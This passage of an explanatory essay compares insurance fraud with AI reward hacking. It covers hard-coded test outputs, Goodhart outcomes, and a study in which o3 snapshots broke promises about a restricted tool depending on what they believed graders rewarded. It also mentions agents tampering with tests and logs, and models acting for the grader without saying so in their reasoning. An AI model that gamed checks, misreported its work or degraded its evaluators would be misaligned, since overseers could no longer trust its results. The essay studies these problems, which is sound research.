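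In the introductory example, half the fraudsters a detector was catching learned to get past it, presumably one at a time or from each other. With image detectors, a single software release could let everyone who uses the software get past them, including people who have never thought about detectors.

A detector also has to work on the files that insurers receive. Gilham points out that the way claimants submit pictures and insurers store them can remove metadata, the information in a file about when and how it was made. An insurer whose own upload system removes this information can't reasonably hold its absence against a claimant.

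### Asking for evidence that is harder to fake

Insurers can rely less on judging a finished picture and more on controlling how it is made. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, lists several options besides detection software:

- photographs from several angles and distances, with an object in view to show the scale
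- the original digital files, or paper documents sent by post
- a live video call in which the insurer's adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera
- more visits in person

A live video call is harder to prepare for than a photograph, because the claimant doesn't know what the adjuster will ask to see. But it takes an employee's time, and an honest claimant may have already thrown out the ruined carpet.

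Original files help because they may carry provenance data, a record of a picture's origin and edits. In the more secure versions, the camera or editing program adds a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone alters the file. A valid signature can show that a picture came from a particular device, but not that the damage happened on the date claimed or that the crash was an accident. It would not have exposed the collision in Aviva's court case.

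By comparing claims with each other, shared databases can show that the same picture, telephone number or bank account has appeared in claims to several insurers. *Are insurers doing enough to share intelligence to combat fraud?* (Purvis, 2026), written for the ABI, points to criminals who work across sectors and borders. The Insurance Fraud Bureau, a British industry body, has a five-year plan for closer cooperation, according to Insurance Business' *Insurance fraud in UK climbs to record £1.16 billion*. Australian insurers are also responding jointly. As with the shared addresses in California, a match is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove fraud, since a busy repair shop will appear in hundreds of honest claims.

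Every extra check gives fraud teams more alerts to review. Gilham told Insurance Times that new risk signals are adding to the pressure on teams that already receive them from several sources. He also warned that claimants may dispute the insurer's own digital evidence as AI-made. Claimants might raise that objection today to the video that exposed the false witnesses in Aviva's case, so insurers need careful records of where their recordings came from and who has handled them.

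Requests for more proof take up honest claimants' time and delay their claims, much as a raised cutoff burdened the eligible people who had to meet it. Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect by slowing down or wrongly denying genuine claims. Some requests are also much harder for some people to meet. Aviva mentions travel claims in which people submitted supporting documents after the event, and the documents did not hold up when checked. But a traveller who fell ill abroad may also have to ask the hospital for paperwork weeks later, so late documents alone are weak evidence of fraud.

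### Honest claims written by a chatbot

Many people now use a chatbot to write or tidy a claim. Some in the industry think this leads honest customers into fraud. Karl Parr, a claims director at the insurer AXA, warns in *Axa’s Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (Hughes, 2026) that such help may make fraud seem normal. The editorial *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) calls on insurers and technology providers to act.

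Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a leak soaked her carpet and sofa, and asks for a strong claim letter. The chatbot's draft says the leak destroyed the carpet, the underlay and the sofa. The underlay may well be ruined, but she hasn't looked, and the sofa might dry out. If she signs without checking, she has claimed for more than she knows she lost. Aviva says it rejects entire home insurance claims when it finds exaggeration, so a careless sentence about £500 of underlay could put a genuine £3,000 claim at risk. Whether her insurer should call this fraud depends on what she knew, which is hard to tell from a fluent letter.

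The opposite danger is that insurers treat the style itself as a sign of deceit. Insurance Times reports that models can be trained to assess whether a person or an AI wrote the text of a claim. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only who wrote the text, not whether the claim is true. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are false, and that 60% of dishonest claimants and 40% of honest ones use a chatbot. The detector flags 300 false claims and 3,800 honest ones, so about 7% of the flagged claims are false, barely more than the 5% expected from choosing claims at random. If honest claimants come to use chatbots at the same rate as dishonest ones, the flag will be no better than choosing at random.

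Such a flag would probably also affect people who find formal writing difficult more than others, including those writing in a second language, because they benefit most from writing help. Insurers already struggle to tell deliberate deception from opportunism and financial hardship, as Worsfold (2026) reports in *The changing face of insurance fraudsters*. A measure of writing style would make that harder, because it depends on how people write instead of what they lost.

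Both concerns can be valid, because one is about false statements and the other is about wording. An insurer could measure the first by investigating a random sample of claims and comparing how often false statements appeared in AI-assisted claims and in other claims for similar losses. Investigating only the claims that sounded artificial would bring back the problem of selective labels. In individual cases, it makes more sense to ask about facts, so the insurer could list each item in the letter and ask the woman to confirm that she had seen the damage herself. She could then correct the underlay before anyone accused her.

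Chatbots also help people argue with insurers. Barry, a claims director, describes increasingly sophisticated "pseudo-legal" demands in *How the rise in AI claimants could change PI* (2026). PI is professional indemnity insurance, which covers professionals such as architects when clients blame them for losses. A long letter full of doubtful legal points costs money to answer even if the complaint is baseless. But some of the people sending these letters have good claims and couldn't have afforded a lawyer, so more demands don't necessarily mean more gaming.

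### Will cheap fabrication keep favouring fraudsters?

In the short run, AI probably helps fraudsters more than insurers. American executives said in October 2026 that fake claims made with AI were outpacing the industry's defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026). Australian insurers said much the same in *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). Fraudsters can use a new tool on the day it comes out, while a large insurer has to change its software, procedures and staff training.

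But insurers decide what evidence they will accept, and they don't need to recognise every fake. In the earlier example with a £500 payout and a £2,000 loss for anyone caught, fraud stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 20%, even if fabrication is free. If insurers already catch 10% of false claims, they could reach 20% by visiting one claimant in nine at random, provided that visits always expose false claims and that claimants know the odds. At £150 a visit, this would cost about £17 per claim, averaged over all claims.

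Visits also become better value as fraud spreads. Suppose each visit costs £150 and an insurer cares only about the payments it avoids. If 5% of £2,000 claims are false, inspecting them all saves an average of £100 per claim, so the insurer loses money. At 10%, it saves £200. The break-even point is 7.5%, which puts a rough limit on how far this kind of fraud could spread before insurers had a financial reason to inspect every claim. Below that limit, they may rationally tolerate much of it and recover the cost through everyone's premiums.

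The other long-term response is to get evidence from a third party instead of the claimant. An airline can confirm that it cancelled a flight, and a garage can send its invoice straight to the insurer. A better image generator doesn't help a claimant who never handles the document. Such records can still mislead, as Michigan's use of employers' wage reports showed, and the third party may be dishonest. Aviva already reports that professionals are inflating claims, including a small number of loss assessors, who act for customers in property claims. If insurers trust invoices from garages more than photographs from drivers, a corrupt garage becomes more useful to a fraudster, much as shell companies in Delhi were useful because the tax system gave credit for their invoices.

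## How far the cases carry over to trained AI systems

Someone who sends an insurer a fabricated photograph has decided to deceive it. An AI system can game its objective without deciding to deceive anyone, because training makes any behavior that raises the reward more common.

### How a trick spreads without intent

Programmers test code on inputs for which they already know the right outputs. A program that contains those outputs will pass without solving the problem. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists this trick, known as hard-coding, among the unintended things current AI models routinely do to score well.

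Suppose a model attempts a coding task 100 times. In 10 attempts it hard-codes the outputs, and all 10 pass. In the other 90 it tries to solve the problem, and 30 pass. If training sets each kind of attempt's share of the next round to its share of the passes, hard-coding goes from 10% of attempts to 25%, because it produced 10 of the 40 passes. With the same pass rates, its share rises to 50%, 75% and 90% in the following rounds, even if the model doesn't know that a test exists.

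Biologists have a formula for this kind of change, which George Price published in 1970 to describe gene frequencies under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, the kind of AI that writes text and code. In its simplest form,

change in the share with a trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is 1 for an attempt that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, *w* is the reward, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two go together. In the first round of the example, the covariance is 0.06 and the average reward 0.4, so the share rises by 0.15, from 10% to 25%.

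A trait can also spread when the reward ignores it, if it tends to occur alongside a trait that is rewarded. Suppose long comments, which don't affect the tests, appear in 80% of hard-coded attempts and only 10% of the others. As hard-coding grows from 10% to 90% of attempts, the share of all attempts with long comments grows from 17% to 73%. *Trait Hitchhiking* calls such traits hitchhikers.

If no attempt ever hard-codes, the covariance is zero and selection cannot make hard-coding more common. A claimant, however, can hear about a trick from a neighbour without ever having tried it. This difference is smaller for language models, because their earlier training text includes plenty about cheating on tests.

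The example treats training as copying successful attempts. Real training adjusts the model's parameters, so reinforcing one kind of answer can also change others. The simple formula leaves out this effect.

### When a higher reward means a worse result

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking a formal definition in 2022. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, summarises it as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance under the true reward. If *J* is the average reward, and a model's behaviour changes from π₁ to π₂, this means

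*J*proxy(π₂) > *J*proxy(π₁) and *J*true(π₂) < *J*true(π₁)

In the coding example, the share of attempts that pass rises from 40% to 93% while the share that work falls from 30% to 3%, which is clearly reward hacking. But if the model had also become so much better at real programming that more of its programs worked than before, the same amount of hard-coding would not meet the definition. The everyday sense of "specification gaming" is broader because it also covers cheating that only slows progress.

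Experiments published in 2022 found that pushing a learned reward higher first improved true quality and then reduced it. Suppose the reward after *d* units of training is 10*d*, while true quality is 10*d* − *d*². Quality is 21 when *d* is 3, peaks at 25 when *d* is 5, and falls to 16 when *d* is 8. Meanwhile, the reward rises from 30 to 80, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress. According to Wang and colleagues, quality falls because strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. On these outputs, superficial signs of quality affect the evaluator's score more than quality itself does.

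A fall isn't inevitable, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measured score as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ the error in measuring it. They model optimisation by looking only at cases where *M* exceeds some level *m*, then raising *m*, which can have four outcomes.

| Outcome | As the required score rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
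| Benign | The score stops tracking the goal, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The outcome depends largely on how common extreme errors are. It is benign if, for example, the goal and the error are unrelated and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Among cases with scores near a very high value *m*, the goal then averages about 0.8*m*. These cases are all excellent, although small differences in score are almost useless for telling which is best.

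In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, enormous errors are far more common than enormous values of the goal, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. A very high score therefore nearly always comes from a huge error. With one choice of parameters, once the required score is high, each doubling of it cuts the goal's average value to a quarter.

Nobody knows in general which of these describes a real training reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. They also consider the strong outcome a plausible default. Ignorance about the errors is enough to support a limit, but calling the strong outcome a plausible default requires evidence about the errors, which is scarce. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for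 measurements of how often extreme errors occur in real applications.

In many of the fraud cases, claimants had little reason to keep manipulating a score once it met the cutoff. A Colombian family that needed a score of 47 or lower for health insurance had no reason, as far as the insurance went, to get one of 20. An ordinary training reward is more like Medicare Advantage, where each additional diagnosis nearly always increases the payment. A developer could imitate the cutoff by giving no extra reward for scores above a certain level, but this would also stop rewarding real improvement beyond it.

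### Models that side with the grader

Language models can represent their reward, unlike the robot arm that flipped its Lego block. They train under graders, automated processes that score their outputs, and some reason explicitly about which outputs a grader will probably score highly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far such beliefs drive behaviour. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a reliable way to detect it either, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and act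 accordingly.

The researchers therefore changed the beliefs through further training on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

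grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the users against the grader matters, because otherwise the model might write comprehensions simply because the documents mentioned them often.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots from a training run of o3, an older OpenAI model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

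They also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The 87% figure was close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any invented documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued promises.

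The researchers checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. In one, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a far smaller change in a second model, which Redwood had already judged to be a weaker cheat.

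In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a student on a research course, tried the same approach on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as passing tests.) Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Its training may have been too different from o3's to produce the effect, or the method may depend on details that differed. The two studies support the claim that training can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

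### Why reward-seeking might spread

Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 rounds on one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader checks can each earn reward in every round. If the developer instead splits the rounds evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in just 100 rounds, while the general habit can still earn it in all 1,000. An adviser who can read any agency's rules has a similar advantage over someone who knows one trick.

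In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research formalise this kind of reasoning. Their framework breaks down changes in how common a trait is by the training pressures that cause them. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided training is diverse enough.

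The growing gap in o3 is consistent with this prediction but doesn't test it, because the researchers compared earlier and later points in one run, not runs with more and less varied tasks. A proper test would be to train some copies of a model on a narrow set of tasks and others on a broad set, then measure the gap in each.

Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training against it. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader rewards in the situations used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern that Anthropic researchers found in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour in one test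 of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The failure of the first kind of training to carry over doesn't prove that the models were reward-seeking, because a model that had only learned a narrow habit would do the same.

### Gaming an evaluation and degrading it

Economists have long studied employees whose boss can measure only part of their work. In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, such employees shift their effort towards whatever the boss measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. An answer has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The model behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

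λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)*w* if not

where *w* is how much the developer cares about the quality, *r* is how much the reward pays for it, and λ is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims.

Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, the evaluation covers only accuracy, and *w* and *r* are both 1. The model has 100 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The total value is highest when the model spends 50 units on each. If λ is ½, the weights are 1 and ½, and the model spends 80 units on accuracy and 20 on clarity, which lowers the total value by 5%. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99 units on accuracy and 1 on clarity, and the loss is 23%.

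Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind must occur whenever the evaluation leaves something out and λ is above zero. The result is limited because it depends heavily on the assumption about λ, and the loss could be trivial. The loss also shrinks if the same effort improves several qualities at once, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and clarity.

They argue that each tool an AI agent can use adds something to check, as does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check, and 20 tools create at least 210. A developer who adds five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 with 10 tools and 100 of the 210 with 20, so coverage would drop from 91% to 48% even though the number of checks had doubled.

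So far the evaluation has stayed the same. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime and contrast it with a "Campbell regime", named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, in which an agent makes its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that agents start doing this above some level of capability, once extra effort gains more by confusing the evaluator than by improving the work. They acknowledge that their argument for this is only partial.

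They also write that nobody has cleanly observed this kind of degradation in human organisations. The fraud cases come close. Every convincing fake photograph makes genuine photographs less useful to an insurer, and Delhi's shell companies filed matching returns that defeated the comparison between buyers and sellers. The people involved didn't need to become more capable than the evaluator in general, because cheap software or a cooperative supplier was enough.

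Wider evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime, but in the Campbell regime the agent may undo improvements faster than the developer can make them. It then makes more sense to get evidence that the agent can't influence, as insurers do when a garage sends them its invoice directly. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a more direct problem, in which AI agents rewrite the tests meant to check them or tamper with the logs. The obvious precaution is to keep tests and logs where the agent can't alter them.

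### Rules, costs and differences between agents

People in Kenya gamed the formula more successfully once they had seen it. A trained system doesn't need to know the rule to game it, since it can find the loophole by trial and error. But the honesty results for o3 show that a model's belief about the rule can change its behavior without any further reward. Hiding the grader's criteria could therefore reduce gaming that depends on such beliefs, but not gaming learned by trial and error. Hiding them could also cause mistakes if the model guesses wrong, as happened with the loan applicants who misjudged a hidden cutoff.

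Manipulation cost has a surprisingly close counterpart. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to raise a reward that predicts human preferences, and usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, a statistical measure, and β sets the penalty per unit. In Kenya, the predicted response to a reward was the reward divided by the cost. If training ran until it settled, theory would likewise predict that doubling β halves the response.

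*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tested this by changing the reward for two kinds of formatting. The researchers trained from three saved checkpoints, with and without the change, at three values of β, for 18 runs in all. At first, the model took up the formatting equally fast at every β. The level it eventually settled at did depend on β, but doubling β lowered that level by only about 27%, rather than by half. The researchers suggest that training contains a hidden penalty that adds to β.

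A fine for fraud discourages only lying, whereas the penalty in training also discourages honest improvements, because it applies to any change in behaviour. And some exploits may require very little change. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when extreme rewards are common enough, there is always some behaviour with an arbitrarily high measured reward, a small penalty and a low true reward.

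Differences in gaming ability caused much of the harm in Kenya, and they can also produce wrong rankings when developers compare AI models. Suppose Model A properly solves 60% of the tasks on a test and Model B solves 55%. If both gain another 10 points by gaming, the ranking is still correct, but if only B does, B scores 65% and ranks above A. Within a single training run, though, such differences don't last. People in Kenya who were bad at gaming stayed bad at it, whereas training replaces a model's less successful attempts with more successful ones, as in the example where hard-coding rose from 10% to 90%.

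### Retraining, audits and displacement

When a fraud office retrains its scoring model, the same claimants respond to the new rule. AI developers often update the evaluator and retrain the model in turn. Wang and colleagues argue that this can leave the evaluator and the model with shared blind spots instead of removing them. Developers have one advantage, which is that a released model's parameters usually stay fixed until the next version, so it can't adapt to a new check overnight as a fraud ring can. Its users can still adapt by changing what they ask it to do.

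Random tax audits find fraud that nobody suspected, and they deter people from committing it. Tests that play no part in training can do the first job for AI, as Kutasov and colleagues' audits did, but deterrence has only a rough equivalent. In the coding example, suppose reviewers catch half of the hard-coded attempts and give them no reward. Hard-coding then succeeds half the time, compared with a third for honest attempts, so it keeps spreading, but more slowly. It declines only if reviewers catch more than two-thirds of the hard-coded attempts.

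A larger penalty can make up for fewer checks, much as it does with people. If reviewers catch one hard-coded attempt in ten and subtract 6 points for it, hard-coding earns an average of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, slightly less than an honest attempt. But reviewers can penalise only the tricks they recognise. If they spot crude hard-coding but miss a subtler version, training will favour the subtler version. A model that can tell which tasks reviewers check could also behave well only on those tasks.

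Displacement is perhaps the closest match. Wang and Huang describe developers who patch one hack and then find new gaming in something they hadn't been monitoring, and Medicare's contractors describe a similar pattern in billing schemes. Both accounts are general impressions. AI researchers can measure displacement better, because they can save a model, block one exploit in half of the copies, and count what each group does next. The Delhi study of tax credits had to infer displacement from firms that happened to lose a supplier.

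### Prior aims, repeat runs and rights

Claimants want money regardless of an agency's rules, and the agency can change only which behavior gets them paid. A developer can change which behavior is rewarded, but training also changes the AI system itself. The developer may therefore be able to remove a tendency to game the specification, or may create one that wasn't there.

Not every trained model pursues reward the way a claimant pursues money, either. Maier and colleagues point out that limited data, limited models and imperfect optimisation all prevent training from producing a system that fully satisfies its objective. In one well-known experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Running to the right does not amount to wanting reward, and anyone who assumed it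 did would wrongly expect the agent to go after the coin when someone moved it.

The contrast with claimants could weaken. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek a grader's approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Such a model would have its own aim and something to lose, much like a claimant. Their measurements can't distinguish it from a model that treats approval as an end in itself.

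AI developers have far better ways to investigate gaming than researchers had in the human cases. In Colombia, researchers had no towns unaware of the rule to use for comparison, whereas AI researchers can give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the rule and change nothing else. They can also practise detection on models with known faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits flaws in its reward and conceals that it does so, to test auditing methods.

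Inspection has limits, though. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took an action aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of cases, then, the model took such an action without reasoning openly about the grader, and someone who read only its reasoning would have missed it.

Claimants also have rights that limit what an agency may try. A tax office can't circulate two false rulebooks to see who cheats, and a court may require it to explain its score even if the explanation helps some people game it. A developer who throws away 100 good answers because a filter wrongly marked them as cheating mostly wastes some training. Similar mistakes by an agency can harm families, as the Dutch childcare affair and Australia's Robodebt show, so an error rate that works well in training may be indefensible in a benefit office. When an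 AI system games its objective, the people who need protection are mostly its users and anyone else its actions affect.

### Does the comparison add anything to Goodhart's law?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still find the comparison unnecessary, because it is already well known that targets distort measures, and AI researchers collected dozens of examples of specification gaming without studying insurance claims. On this view, the Colombia and Medicare Advantage cases are just more examples of a known problem.

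Goodhart's law doesn't predict how much distortion to expect or where it will appear. Majka and El-Mhamdi's four outcomes range from success to disaster, and people could cite the law in three of them. Models of claimants are more precise. With the Kenyan model, a designer can set each feature's weight from measured manipulation costs. An AI developer could try something similar by making short training runs, measuring how much each feature changes when its reward is increased, and adjusting the weights before the main run.

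The sceptic can reasonably reply that this help comes from economic theory, not from the fraud cases. Wang and Huang needed only Holmström and Milgrom's theory. The cases contribute most on what happens after a score correctly identifies a problem, which the theory doesn't cover. Delhi's model identified bogus firms accurately, but the inspections didn't significantly increase cancellations or recovered tax. An AI company with an accurate monitor for reward hacking could have the same problem if its staff were too busy to investigate the alerts or unwilling to delay a release. Goodhart's law doesn't predict this problem, because the measure works but people fail to act on it.

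Experiments are needed to determine whether the more precise models predict AI behaviour better than the adage, and the formatting study is an early one. The theory correctly predicted that a larger penalty would reduce the eventual response, which the adage could not have predicted. But it predicted nearly twice the reduction the researchers found, so a developer who used it to choose a penalty would have ended up with more of the unwanted formatting than expected.
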